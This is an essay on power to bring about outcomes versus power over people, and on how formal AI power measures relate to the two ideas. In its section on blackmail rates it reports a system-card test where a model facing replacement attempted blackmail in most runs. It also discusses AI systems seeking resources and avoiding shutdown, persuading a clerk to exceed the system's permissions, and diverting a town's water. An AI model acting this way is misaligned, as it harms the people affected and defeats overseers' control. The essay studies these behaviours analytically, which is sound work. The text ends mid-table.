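# Power to Act and Power over People: What Formal Measures of AI Power Capture

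## Power to bring about outcomes and power over people

Philosophers and political scientists use "power" in two main senses. *Power-to* is an agent's ability to bring about outcomes, whether or not they involve other people. Someone who can swim across a river or open a safe has power-to. *Power-over* is an agent's ability to control or constrain what another agent does, as a judge can with a defendant. The two often go together, because people get much of what they want through other people. But a hermit who farms well has some power-to without having power over anyone. A prison guard may have great power over prisoners and still be able to do very little for himself.

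Over the past two decades, AI researchers have tried to define power as a number that a computer can calculate. Their two best-known measures are empowerment, which measures how far an agent's actions determine what it later observes, and attainable utility, which measures how well an agent could do at a given goal if it pursued it. Neither definition mentions people, so it is not obvious whether these measures capture power to bring about outcomes, power over people, or neither. The answer matters for AI safety, which tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, because a rule that limits one kind of power may do little to limit the other.

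### The classic definitions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) describes a split between theorists who define power as getting someone else to do what you want and those who define it as an ability or capacity to act. Accounts of power as ability usually start with Thomas Hobbes, who in Part I of *Leviathan* (1651) defines a man's power as his "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". The good can be anything that looks good to the man who wants it. The means Hobbes lists include strength, eloquence, riches, reputation and good luck, as well as other people: "Therefore to have servants, is Power; To have Friends, is Power".

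The standard modern version comes from the philosopher Peter Morriss, who defines power as a capacity "to effect outcomes" (quoted in Abizadeh 2023, *The Grammar of Social Power*). The difference between "effect" and "affect" matters here. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, follows Morriss in illustrating it with a man who takes out his wallet to give alms and is robbed by a thief. The man helped to cause the robbery, but he did not exercise power, because he did not want to lose his money. An undercover police officer who takes out a wallet to catch the thief does exercise power, even though the movement is the same. Abizadeh therefore takes the core of an agent's power to be the capacity to obtain what the agent *might* want. The test is whether the outcome would come about if the agent favoured it.

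The other tradition treats power as a relation between people. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the sociologist Max Weber (1922) defined power (*Macht*) as the probability that someone in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". He thought this too broad for much sociological use, because almost any personal quality or circumstance can put someone in a position to impose his will. So he added a narrower concept, *Herrschaft* (usually translated as domination or imperative control), the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content.

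The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), made the relation between people into a formula. His intuitive idea was that A has power over B to the extent that A can "get B to ...". A man on a street corner who commands every driver to keep to the right has no power over the drivers, though they all do as he says, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who turns the traffic left at a junction where most of it normally goes straight ahead does have power over them. Dahl's measure of the amount of power, which he wrote as M, is the difference between two probabilities:

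M = P(B does x, if A does w) − P(B does x, if A does not do w)

Dahl's example is a student, Jones, who has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it and the chance stays at one in a hundred, M is zero and Dahl has no power over Jones by that means. If Dahl threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, M is 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98. Each value of M applies to only one means and one response, and Dahl saw no satisfying way to combine values across different responses and different numbers of people into a single score. He also deliberately restricted the formula to relations among human beings.

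The same author can belong to both traditions. Abizadeh points out that eleven years before *Leviathan*, Hobbes wrote that one man's power is simply the excess of his power above another's, since equal powers that oppose each other cancel out. English makes it easy to slide between the two ideas because it has one word for both, while Latin has two. Steven Lukes (2005), in *Power*, takes the Latin terms from Spinoza, who used *potentia* for the power of things in nature, people included, "to exist and act", and *potestas* for the power that one person holds over another. In Spinoza's account, somebody subject to another's *potestas* becomes free to the extent that he can repel force and live by his own judgment. Lukes treats *potestas* as one variety of *potentia*, which other theorists dispute, and he describes it as having others in your power "by constraining their choices". That is a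 stronger condition than Dahl's, since one person can change what another does without constraining his choices.

### Why AI safety researchers wanted a number

Lukes borrows from Morriss a list of three reasons for asking who has power: to assign responsibility, to judge a society, and, more practically, to find out what others can do for you or to you. For the practical reason, Morriss cites a remark by the political theorist Brian Barry that the powerful people in any society must include those whom the CIA would want to bribe. AI safety researchers took up the subject mainly for this practical reason. They wanted to know what a capable AI system might do to people, and they wanted to know it before anyone could say what goal the system would have.

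Their worry resembles an idea in Hobbes. Lukes recalls that Hobbes's man seeks power to assure "the way of his future desires", and he can sensibly do this before he knows what those desires will be. Similarly, an AI system with the goal of curing a disease and one with the goal of winning at chess would probably both do better with more computing power and more money, and both would do worse if somebody switched them off. AI researchers use the term instrumental convergence for this pattern, in which agents with very different final goals gain from the same intermediate steps. If the pattern holds widely, a capable system may well try to acquire power whatever its designers meant it to do, and it may do so at the expense of the people around it.

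Stated this way, the argument is loose, because it refers to "most" goals without saying which goals count, and to "more" power without saying how much more, or more of what. If power can be measured as a number, a mathematician can try to prove the claim, and an engineer can test whether it holds for a trained system or penalise the system for gaining power. But both systems would benefit mostly from abilities and resources, while much of what people fear is control over human beings. Anyone who penalises gains in abilities and resources in the hope of preventing control over people needs to know how the two are related.

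### States, actions and values

Most of the AI measures start from a *Markov decision process*, a model in which one agent chooses actions in states, with fixed probabilities for the next state. For example, a traveller at a gate can be in one of two states, outside or inside. From outside, the traveller can ask for the gate to open or not ask. Asking leads inside with probability 0.9 and leaves the traveller outside with probability 0.1. Not asking always leaves the traveller outside. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so how often the traveller has asked before makes no difference.

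A *reward* is a number that says how good a step is for the agent, and here the traveller gets 1 for reaching the inside, after which nothing more happens. A *policy* is a rule that says what the agent does in each state, such as "always ask". The *value* of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there on. Later rewards usually count for less, which the model achieves by multiplying them by a discount factor, say 0.9, for each step of delay. Under "always ask", the value V of being outside then satisfies

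V = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × V

because nine times in ten the traveller collects the reward at once, and one time in ten the traveller is back at the start, a step later. The solution is 0.9/0.91, or about 0.99. Under "never ask" the value is zero. A different goal is just a different assignment of rewards to the same states and actions, and this is what makes it possible to ask how well placed an agent is for many goals at once.

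A *Markov game* is the same model with several agents. Each agent has its own actions and rewards, and their joint actions determine the probabilities of the next state. If a porter keeps the gate, he is a second agent who chooses, for his own reasons, whether to open it. Fixing the porter's policy turns the game back into a decision process for one agent. For example, if his policy is to open the gate nine times in ten when he hears a request and otherwise keep it shut, the traveller faces exactly the probabilities given above, and the model no longer includes a porter.

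### Three gates that respond alike

That last step suggests a test case for measures of power. An agent stands before a gate and can ask once for it to open, or not ask. The case has three versions, which differ in why the gate opens. In each, the gate opens nine times in ten if the agent asks and never if the agent does not.

| Gate | Opens if the agent asks | Opens if the agent does not ask | Why it opens | Cost of refusing |
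|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | 0.9 | 0 | A mechanism responds to the voice | None, since a lock cannot refuse |
| Willing porter | 0.9 | 0 | He is glad to help | Nothing |
| Porter who fears dismissal | 0.9 | 0 | The agent can cost him his job | His job |

An observer who only counted requests and openings could not tell the three cases apart, and the classic definitions mostly don't distinguish them either. By Hobbes's standard, the agent has the same present means of getting inside in all three. The willing porter is the agent's friend and the porter who fears dismissal is his servant, and Hobbes counted having either as power. Morriss's capacity to effect outcomes is also the same in each case. Dahl's formula gives 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 for both porters. It would give the same result for the lock, but Dahl confined power to relations among people, which excludes the lock.

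Weber's phrase "despite resistance" comes closer to distinguishing the two porters. If the willing porter changed his mind, the agent would have no way to make him open the gate, whereas the threat to the other porter's job is meant to overcome that kind of reluctance. Lukes's description distinguishes them more clearly. Only the porter who fears dismissal has his choices constrained, so only his case looks like power-over in that sense. His choices are constrained even though he could keep the gate shut and take the consequences, because someone else has attached a penalty to that option. Jones was in the same position, since he could have left the book unread and failed the course.

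A reader who prefers Dahl's broader notion may say that the agent also has power over the willing porter, though of a harmless kind. This is defensible, and Abizadeh also holds that power over people can be welcome to them. But a high score on a measure of power in this broader sense does not distinguish a favour from a threat.

### Four questions for any measure

The gates yield four questions to put to a formal measure of power.

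1. Does it record an ability, or only the use of that ability? An agent who never asks could still get through any of the gates. Equally, the porter who fears dismissal is in the agent's power on a day when nobody comes to the gate. To equate a power with the occasions of its use is what philosophers call the exercise fallacy.

2. Does it record outcomes, or only resources? Dahl called an actor's resources the base of his power and described the base as inert until the actor exploits it somehow. A full purse does nothing at a gate whose porter takes no bribes. The vehicle fallacy is the mistake of equating a power with whatever gives rise to it, and a measure that simply adds up money or computing power is open to it.

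3. Does it single out other agents? A measure of power-to need not, and can treat the lock and the porters alike without any error. A measure of power-over has to know which parts of the world are agents with choices of their own.

4. Does it register what refusal would cost them? The economist John Harsanyi (1962), in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two-person bargaining*, argued that the change A can cause in B's behaviour is not enough to measure power. An adequate measure, in his view, must also contain what it costs A to acquire or use the power, and what it would cost B not to comply. He called B's cost of noncompliance the *strength* of A's power over B. With the willing porter that strength is zero. With the porter who fears dismissal it is whatever the job is worth to him, so it rises if he has children to feed and falls if there is another gate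 down the road in need of a porter, although the gate itself goes on opening nine times in ten.

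## The exercise fallacy and the vehicle fallacy

The philosopher Anthony Kenny described both fallacies in *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975), using examples from older theories of the physical world. David Hume had dismissed the distinction between a power and its exercise as frivolous, and Kenny took this as an attempt to reduce powers to their exercise. René Descartes had tried to identify all the powers of bodies with their geometrical properties, and Kenny took this as an attempt to reduce powers to their vehicles. A power's vehicle is whatever in a thing gives it that power. Morriss applied both criticisms to social power in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987, second edition 2002), and Lukes used them in 2005 against political scientists, sociologists and military analysts.

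Both mistakes replace a disposition, a property that something has even when it is not showing it, with something easier to observe. Braham (2004), in *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*, gives two examples in a chapter written with the economist Manfred Holler. A grain of salt is soluble even if it never touches water, and the US Congress has the power to override a presidential veto by a two-thirds majority even under a president who never vetoes anything. But salt dissolves whenever it sits in enough water for long enough, while a person who has everything needed to use a power may decide not to. Kenny calls such powers two-way. We can therefore conclude much less from a person's inactivity than from that of a grain of salt.

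### Winning votes and owning weapons

Lukes finds the exercise fallacy in Dahl, Nelson Polsby and other political scientists who equated power with success in decision-making. For *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl recorded who got their way in New Haven on urban renewal, school desegregation and party nominations. Different groups won on different issues, which he and his followers took as evidence that no single elite ruled the city. But this method covers only conflicts that reach a decision. Two of Dahl's critics, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, pointed out that a group can also have power by keeping an issue from coming up in public. Such a group may have no recorded victories because nobody got as far as opposing it. Lukes admits that the first edition of his own book (1974) also dealt only with the exercise of power.

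Dahl's formula of 1957 is in better shape than his fieldwork, since a policeman can score highly on it without ever raising his hand.

Lukes illustrates the vehicle fallacy with sociologists who equate power with wealth and status, and military analysts who equate it with forces and weapons. The United States had far more forces and weapons than its opponents in Vietnam and postwar Iraq, and Lukes thinks it discovered in both places that military superiority is not the same as power. Its forces could destroy almost any target they chose but could not reliably produce the political outcome the war was for, and counting aircraft would not reveal that limit.

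A theorist can avoid one fallacy and commit the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Iris Marion Young rejected the idea that power is a thing people own in larger or smaller amounts. That is a fair objection to measuring power by counting resources. But she also held, following Michel Foucault, that power exists only in action, which would mean that Congress has no power to override a veto until the president vetoes a bill.

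### Unwilling or unable

Braham and Holler find a less obvious form of the exercise fallacy in game theory, where some researchers measure a player's power only by the moves that a rational player would make. In one of their examples, a company's major shareholder needs the support of either of two minor shareholders to set its policy. The major shareholder offers one of them almost nothing, and he accepts because the other would accept if he refused. The game theorists Stefan Napel and Mika Widgrén concluded that the minor shareholders are more or less powerless.

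An older measure, the Banzhaf index, gives a different result. A player's score is the share of all coalitions including him that would win with him and lose without him. The major shareholder scores 3/4 and each of the others 1/4. Braham and Holler defend this result because a minor shareholder can turn the offer down, even though his preferences mean he never would. They compare him to a Robinson Crusoe with a novel and a Wagner opera on his laptop. If Crusoe always reads the novel because he finds Wagner gloomy, it would be absurd to say that he is unable to watch the opera. They conclude that a measure of an agent's power must leave out that agent's own preferences.

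They allow that if someone has a phobia so strong that he could not choose an option under any circumstances, the option is not open to him, and he has less power than someone who merely dislikes it.

### Dowding's defence of resources

Keith Dowding, a political scientist, denies that the vehicle fallacy is a fallacy. In whisky, for example, alcohol is the vehicle of the power to intoxicate. Kenny and Morriss hold that the power and the alcohol are different things. Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, replies that their connection is not accidental, because intoxication is a "naturally necessary" feature of alcohol and people developed alcoholic drinks on purpose, for alcohol's pleasant effects and because it destroyed germs. If the power lies in the alcohol, it seems pedantic to say that measuring the alcohol is measuring the wrong thing.

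Dowding's more important point is that resources give a misleading picture of power only when researchers measure them in isolation. The power of money depends on how much other people have. A thousand pounds gives someone a lot of power in a village where nobody else has fifty, but almost none at an auction full of millionaires. Less tangible resources are also relative. Dowding mentions studies of US state supreme courts which found that, where judges vote in order of seniority, decisions go with the first voters more often than under other orders. An early place in the voting order is a resource that exists only in relation to the other places. Studying how resources are distributed is therefore a reasonable way to find out who has power.

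Morriss's distinction between meaning and explanation answers the point about whisky. To say that whisky can intoxicate means that people who drink enough of it get drunk, and the alcohol in it explains why. People knew that whisky could intoxicate long before they knew any chemistry, and a drink that made them drunk through some other ingredient would have the same power. Dowding's appeal to natural necessity strengthens the explanation but does not make it part of the meaning. He also notes that a first drink may affect an alcoholic strongly, so even with whisky the same quantity of the vehicle does not always have the same effect.

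The distinction is a weaker reply to Dowding's second point. He could accept it and still say that relative resources are the right thing to measure, just as a distiller measures alcohol to find out how strong a whisky is. This is reasonable, but the distiller can rely on the measurement only because people have already found out what alcohol does to drinkers. Vietnam is a harder case, because American superiority was already a relative measure and the United States still lost. A defender of resources can reply that the list of resources should have included local support and the willingness to bear losses. But these belong on the list because they help bring about the outcome, so the longer list depends on a prior idea of power as an ability.

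The political scientist Pansardi reads Dowding as reducing power to power resources and argues that we need a concept of power as well. In *Power, Luck and Freedom*, Dowding calls his own account static and accepts that static accounts leave out the contingencies of strategic interaction, such as misperception and chance. The only part of the vehicle fallacy objection that survives is the claim that resources and power are different things. Researchers can still count resources, provided they have some evidence of what those resources can do in the setting they care about.

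### Ability and ableness

Resources often fail to produce results because the circumstances are wrong. Morriss distinguishes an agent's *ability*, which is what it can do across a range of circumstances, from its *ableness*, which is what it can do in its current circumstances. A strong swimmer in a desert has the ability to swim but not the ableness.

Dowding (1990), in *Ableness and ability*, argues that the distinction fails for committees. Suppose that three people decide by majority vote. The third person's vote settles the matter only if the first two disagree, in which case that person is pivotal. Barry held that a pivotal voter has power as ableness but not as ability. Dowding thinks the voter has neither, because being pivotal depends on how everyone's preferences combine. Each member instead has a resource, a vote, which can be powerful under the right conditions.

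Dowding is right that the third member did nothing to become pivotal. But when the other two disagree, anyone who wanted to bribe the committee would go to the third member, and the bribe would be just as effective even if that member became pivotal by chance. A member's longer-term standing depends instead on all the ways the others could vote. The other two can vote in four ways and disagree in two, so the third vote is decisive in half the cases. By symmetry, the same is true of the other members, whatever their opinions. This average over possible situations is close to what Morriss means by ability.

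An AI system can have an ability without the corresponding ableness. A model that has the skills to break into a server keeps that ability even when it runs on a computer with no network connection. It lacks the ableness to break in, but somebody can restore that by plugging in a network cable.

### Power and luck

Getting what you want doesn't prove that you have power either. Braham gives the example of a slave whose preferences perfectly match his master's, so that the slave always gets what he wants but may have no power at all.

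Barry tried to separate the two using probabilities, as *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) sets out in detail. *Luck* is an agent's chance of a welcome outcome if it does nothing, and *decisiveness* is how much that chance rises if it tries. At each of the three gates, the agent has a luck of 0 and a decisiveness of 0.9. If the gate also opened half the time without a request, luck would be 0.5 and decisiveness 0.4, but an agent who asked would get through as often as before. For Barry, power is how much opposition an agent can overcome, so it depends on how wide a range of unfavourable preferences the agent can be decisive against. If Mexico's interests happen to match those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful.

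Dowding used this to define an actor's power as the probability that he gets what he wants if he acts, across all possible worlds that differ from the actual one only in the other actors' preferences. This definition gives different answers for the three gates. The porter might or might not want to open the gate, and might or might not care about his job. If these four combinations count equally, the chances of getting through on request are as follows.

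| Porter wants to open | Porter cares about his job | Lock | Porter under no threat | Porter under threat of dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Yes | No | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| No | Yes | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| No | No | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.675 |

The threat adds to the agent's power because it works on a porter who would rather refuse. The lock scores highest, since it has no preferences that could change. This improves on Dahl's formula, which gave both porters 0.9. But the result depends on which preferences vary and how much weight each combination gets, and a porter with children to feed is unlikely to stop caring about his job. Taken literally, the definition also gives power over the sunrise to someone who wants the sun to rise and claps his hands, since he gets what he wants in every one of these worlds. Barry avoids this by subtracting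 what would have happened anyway. The AI measure POWER has a related problem, since an agent can do well at a goal that would have been met without its help.

Lukes and Haglund object mainly to what Dowding does with the distinction. He holds that some groups are *systematically lucky*, meaning that the structure of society gets them what they want without their acting. His example is capitalists, who rarely need to intervene because governments that want to win the next election avoid moving towards socialism. Lukes and Haglund reply that capitalists constrain politicians just by carrying on their normal business, since a government's electoral prospects depend on how capitalists behave. They add that a comparison with Scandinavia shows it is not fate that capitalists do better in some countries than in others, and that chance cannot explain an advantage that lasts for generations. They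 also think it is a mistake to tie power to deliberate, positive action. An investor can put people he has never heard of out of work, and the United States under George W. Bush showed its power by *not* ratifying the Kyoto protocol on climate change.

Their criticism of "systematic luck" is convincing, but their own account is so broad that it is hard to say when somebody benefits without having power. Abizadeh's test is whether the outcome would have changed if the agent had wanted something different. He describes a mafia godfather whose henchmen guess his wishes and carry them out before he speaks. The godfather does nothing, but he has power because his henchmen would do something else if he wanted it. A man who enjoys clean water from a system that needs no maintenance only benefits, because the same water would come out of the tap even if he preferred kombucha.

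The test works well in these cases, but Abizadeh also stretches it to attribute power to a small capitalist who cannot move his business, and who enjoys low taxes because the government fears that other capitalists will leave. If this capitalist alone came to want higher taxes, taxes would stay low. His wishes match the outcome because they match those of the capitalists who can leave, so Barry's term, "luck", seems to fit better than "power".

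### Blackmail rates and compute thresholds

AI assessments use both the exercise of power and its vehicles as evidence. In May 2025, the AI company Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's capabilities and risks. In one test, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails revealing that another AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In one version of the test, the model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs.

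This figure shows what the model tends to do, which was the test's purpose, but it would be a poor measure of power. A model that never attempted blackmail would have read the same emails and had the same hold over the engineer. Because the engineer was fictional, the runs also could not show whether the threat would have worked on a real one. An attempt to exercise power can fail, as in Abizadeh's example of a would-be leader who orders people to march and gets only a loud refusal.

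Developers who train the model until its blackmail rate falls to zero may have changed only its inclinations, leaving its ability intact, like a Robinson who no longer likes Wagner but still has the disc. One way to check is to try hard to bring the behaviour back, with different instructions or a little more training. If it returns easily, the model was unwilling rather than unable, but if nothing brings it back, the case looks more like Braham and Holler's phobia.

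The European Union's AI Act bases a threshold on a vehicle, training computation. Its rules for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, presume that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Legislators had practical reasons for this, since a developer can count operations before anyone has tested the model. Developers can also contest the presumption, so the Act does not simply equate computation with capability. But Dowding's point about money applies here. A fixed threshold does not account for how much computation other developers use, so the models above it become less exceptional as all developers use more. Developers also learn to get better results from the same amount of computation.

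Judging a system's power by its observed successes tends to understate it, while judging by its resources tends to overstate it. If a system repeatedly brings about an outcome that would not have happened anyway, it evidently can do so, but a lack of observed success proves little because the system may not have tried. A lack of resources can rule out an outcome only if the outcome requires them, and having plenty of resources doesn't guarantee success. Empowerment doesn't rely on either kind of evidence, because it is calculated from all the actions open to an agent and what they would lead to, whether or not the agent ever takes them.

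An AI agent's permissions are only partial evidence of its ableness. They are easy to count, because a company can list exactly which accounts and files the agent may use, and withdrawing one can prevent an outcome at once. But an agent without permission to make a payment may still bring it about by persuading a clerk who has that permission, and a list of the agent's own permissions would not include the clerk.

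## Is power over people a kind of power to bring about outcomes?

When an agent persuades a clerk to make a payment, it brings about an outcome and also gets a person to do something. Some philosophers hold that power-over is one kind of power-to, namely the ability to bring about other people's compliance, while others think the two are separate concepts. If power-over is a kind of power-to, a good measure of power-to should already include it, but if it is a separate relation, it needs its own measure.

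### Compliance as an outcome

In 1974 Lukes argued against defining power as power-to because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, this obscures "the conflictual aspect of power". He thought people who chose to study power cared most about that conflict. By the second edition of his book (2005), he had changed his mind and treated power-over as derived from power-to, as the philosopher Amy Allen had done in 1999. The argument is that power-to is the ability to bring about outcomes, and another person's obedience is an outcome, so the ability to bring about that obedience is a power-to.

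Lukes and Haglund quote Dowding's distinction between *outcome power*, the ability to bring about outcomes or help to do so, and *social power*, the ability to do this by deliberately changing other actors' incentives. Anyone with social power therefore also has outcome power. Gilabert's *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* is even more inclusive. It defines agents' power over an outcome as the extent to which they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs, and it counts the shaping of social relations among the outcomes.

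Gilabert defends this breadth against the philosopher Rainer Forst, who limits power to influencing the reasons on which other people act. For Forst, a dictator who threatens a dissident with prison exercises power, but a dictator who locks him up treats him as an object, which more likely shows that power has broken down. Gilabert replies that the threat works only if the dissident believes the dictator can carry it out, and that being able to carry it out is itself a power. Dictators also sometimes acquire rifles and prison cells just to get rid of people, whatever effect this has on everyone else. Gilabert's reply seems right. A measure that covered only the choices people make under an AI system's influence would leave out a system's power to physically confine them.

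The philosophers Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg held that power-to and power-over are different concepts. Pitkin traced "power" to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, which both mean to be able, and took power to be whatever makes somebody able to do something. A hermit can have power in this sense, but power over someone requires a second person. This difference doesn't refute Lukes's argument, because power-over could require a second person and still be a kind of power-to, just as a landlord must have a tenant and is still a kind of owner.

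The willing porter is a bigger problem for the argument. If the ability to bring about another person's conduct were enough for power-over, the traveller would have power over him as well as over the porter who fears dismissal. Lukes and Allen avoid this result by defining power-over more narrowly, as the capacity to *impose* one's will on others, which excludes the willing porter.

That makes power-over a kind of power-to in roughly the way theft is a kind of taking. Knowing who has a bicycle now isn't enough to tell whether they stole it; we also need to know whether the owner agreed. Likewise, the traveller's ability counts as power-over because of a fact about the porter, and a description of the outcome ("the porter opens the gate") can leave that fact out.

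### Adding an inequality

In *Power over the Minds of Others*, the philosopher Peter Baumann and the historian Gisela Cramer take an intermediate position, drawing on their 2017 article. They accept that power-over is a form of power-to, but they think that power-over also requires inequality. All citizens can have an equal power to vote, but if A can get his way against B's resistance, B cannot at the same time get his way against A's. Inequality alone is not enough, since being a better singer than someone gives you no power over them. A must also be able to secure B's cooperation, or at least keep B from interfering, when B is initially unwilling.

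An obvious objection is that two countries that can destroy each other seem to have power over each other. Baumann and Cramer answer that this is an equilibrium of powers-to, and that even if it did count as mutual power-over, it would be a special case. But their argument from conflicting goals works for only one conflict at a time. An employer may be able to make a mechanic work on Sundays, while the mechanic, as the only person who can repair the machines, can make the employer raise his pay. Baumann and Cramer can allow for this because they treat power-over as relative to particular goals. But then a single figure for the employer's power over the mechanic would be a poor guide to which of them has more power overall.

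They describe three ways of having power over someone. The first is to make an action impossible, as when a strong man at an auction holds down a rival's arm so that he cannot bid. The second is to attach a penalty or a reward to what the other person does. The third is to change what the other person wants, for instance by controlling his surroundings or the information he gets, so that no conflict arises.

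This last form is a problem for the gate example. Suppose somebody has trained a porter from childhood to love opening gates for travellers. He now looks exactly like the willing porter, and by refusing he would lose nothing that anyone could threaten to take away. Harsanyi's measure, the cost of noncompliance, would not help here. Baumann and Cramer would ask whether the person who shaped his preferences bypassed his free and rational consent. Answering that requires knowing the porter's history, not only what he would do today.

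### Highwaymen and car buyers

Pansardi (2011), in *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, argues that power-to and power-over are two aspects of a single concept of social power. Many theorists suppose that power-over is a relation between people while power-to is only a disposition of one person, but she argues that power-to refers to social relations as well. Her reason, quoted in Ekström and Stevanovic (2023), *Conversation analysis and power*, is that both consist in obtaining an outcome through "the changing of someone else's incentive structure". She applies this even to things that people do by themselves, since they can do them only if others don't interfere.

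Morriss (2012), in *A response to Pamela Pansardi*, agrees that we depend on one another, but calls this a substantive point rather than a conceptual one. He finds the point anticipated in Adrian Mitchell's novel *Man Friday*, in which Friday comes home and tells his fellow islanders he has heard that people in England can live indoors only if they pay somebody. The tribe's doctor asks whether the English are too foolish to build their own huts, and Friday explains that they don't own the land. So whether an Englishman can build a hut depends on what landowners will let him do. But saying that he can build one means the same in England as on the island, and only the explanation of why he can or can't differs.

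Morriss also thinks that Pansardi's notion of power-over is too loose. A highway robber changes his victim's incentives by making it dangerous to keep the purse. Someone who buys a car at a price the dealer would accept from anybody changes the dealer's incentives much less. Morriss admits that a keen haggler may be a little like the robber, but he assumes that professional dealers have a price below which they will not sell. The buyer therefore has a power-to that works through the dealer without being power over the dealer.

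Other car sales are harder to classify. Baumann and Cramer suggest that making an excessively low offer to someone who desperately needs money is arguably a use of power. The robber and the low bidder both profit because the other person's alternative is bad, but only the robber made it bad.

Pansardi answered Morriss that a relational interpretation best captures how social and political theorists use the concept. She added that she had been comparing two families of definitions and had not set out to define power-over precisely. Her first point is a fair description of what such theorists study, but it does not rebut Morriss, because they can study only the abilities that depend on other people without changing what "ability" means.

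Even so, Pansardi's observation is useful for measuring the power of an AI system. Almost everything such a system can do depends on people not switching it off, revoking its permissions or ignoring its output. Its power-to can therefore grow without any change in the system, because people interfere less. It can also grow through power-over. Ekström and Stevanovic point out that someone who determines what other people do can achieve a lot through them, which adds to that person's own capacities, though they also hold that power-to does not imply domination. These links between the two kinds of power are reasons to expect them to rise together in many cases, but researchers can check whether they do only by measuring them separately.

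### With help and despite resistance

Abizadeh shares Morriss's view of power as a capacity to bring about outcomes, and he tries to give other people a definite place in the definition. His analysis, which he calls the grammar of social power, describes an agent's power in a given social setting by specifying which outcomes (O) the agent can bring about, who helps (X), and whose resistance the agent can overcome (Y). Either X or Y may be empty. The capacity to bring about O is power-to, help from X makes it power-with, and the ability to overcome Y's resistance makes it power-despite-resistance.

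Abizadeh uses power-despite-resistance to explain why so many theorists have thought that all social power is power over others. Following Weber, they assumed that social power always involves overcoming resistance, and they confused this with power-over. But either can exist without the other. A party that passes a law against the opposition's votes has power despite resistance, but not power over the opposition, which still votes as it likes. An officer whose soldiers would never think of disobeying has power over them without having to overcome resistance. Weber's assumption also leaves out assistance, which was central to Hannah Arendt's account of power as acting together. Abizadeh thinks people can have power with others through joint intentional action or through looser coordination, strategic or not.

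Abizadeh later gave an example of how easy it is to overlook power-with. Three assassins want to push a car over a cliff with their victim in the boot. None of them can move it alone, but any two can, and all three push. He points out that no single assassin makes the difference, since the other two would have managed without him, but each plays a part in the killing. Dahl's formula gives each assassin zero if the other two push regardless, and also if the other two stand idle, because one man can't move the car. Three AI agents working together would also each score zero if a researcher measured each one while treating the behaviour of the others as fixed.

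In the gate example, Abizadeh's grammar lists nobody in the case of the lock. The willing porter belongs in X, among those who assist. The porter who fears dismissal seems to belong there too, since he opens the gate, though he might rather not. Abizadeh can accept this, because he holds that power-over and power-with are compatible and that each can be the basis of the other. But then the grammar records that the traveller had help without recording how he got it.

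In *Partners and Patients*, the philosopher Niko Kolodny (2023) raises a different objection, that this grammar makes all agential power social. It includes cases where an agent can bring about an outcome with nobody assisting or resisting, so a hermit's ability to grow turnips would count as social power. Abizadeh could reply that the social setting is part of his definition. He has since remarked that, among other people, even the power to lift boulders depends partly on nobody being disposed to prevent it. But this brings back Pansardi's difficulty, because nearly every ability is social if non-interference is enough to make it so.

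In Kolodny's version, an agent's social power is the capacity to effect O with the assistance of X, *thereby affecting patients Y*. The patients are the people the outcome affects, and the definition no longer mentions resistance. It therefore covers people who neither help nor resist. Abizadeh describes a devout tyrant who cares only about obeying his religious adviser and never thinks about his subjects, although their well-being depends entirely on what he does. An AI system that diverted a town's water to cool its own servers would be in a similar position. The residents might not find out until their taps ran dry, and could hardly resist before then.

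The revision handles these cases better, but it also includes many effects on people that don't involve control. A farmer with an unusually good harvest affects her neighbours by lowering the price of wheat, but she doesn't control them. A researcher can use Kolodny's notion of patients to identify whose lives to examine, but would still need to find out whether the agent can constrain what those people do.

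### Getting one's way without acting

All of this still assumes that agents get what they want by doing something. In December 2025, Abizadeh argued that agents can also have power without acting. In his example, a godfather's henchmen guess what he wants and carry it out. Abizadeh calls this *elicitory power*. Agents have it when outcomes vary with what they want, but not through their intentional actions.

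Several things can produce this power. In one version of the case, the henchmen fear the godfather's revenge. In another, he is a figurehead who could not punish anyone, but his men would fall with him if a rival gang defeated him, so they use his preferences to coordinate. In a third, he is old and bedridden, the rivals are gone, and the henchmen serve him because they can no longer imagine another life. Abizadeh also describes a charismatic prophet whose admirers enjoy serving her. Only the first godfather rules by threat, so we can't tell from elicitory power alone whether the people who respond to it are under constraint.

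A critic might say that the first godfather does act, since his reputation comes from things he did earlier. Abizadeh answers that the godfather used his power then to create a position from which he now benefits passively. A critic could also object that his power lies in the revenge he *would* take. But the henchmen would behave the same way if he could no longer take revenge, as long as they didn't know it.

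Perhaps his best argument is about a society that attends closely to how light-skinned people want to be treated. A darker-skinned person there buys skin-lightening cream, and people begin to treat him as he wishes. He has plainly exercised power to get that result. It would be odd to say that a light-skinned neighbour, who gets the same treatment without the trouble and expense, has no such power.

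A measure of the best an agent can do with its own actions is liable to give this odd answer. Suppose that a fourth gate has a porter who can tell what the traveller wants and ignores requests. The gate opens nine times in ten if the traveller wants it open, whether or not he asks, and stays shut if he wants it shut. For a traveller who wants to get in, asking makes no difference, so Dahl's formula gives 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. A measure based on how much the traveller's actions reveal about what happens next would also give zero.

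Averaging over goals does not solve the problem if the porter's behaviour stays fixed while the goals change. Suppose the traveller is equally likely to want the gate open or shut, and the score is his chance of getting what he wants if he acts as well as he can.

| Porter | Traveller wants it open | Traveller wants it shut | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
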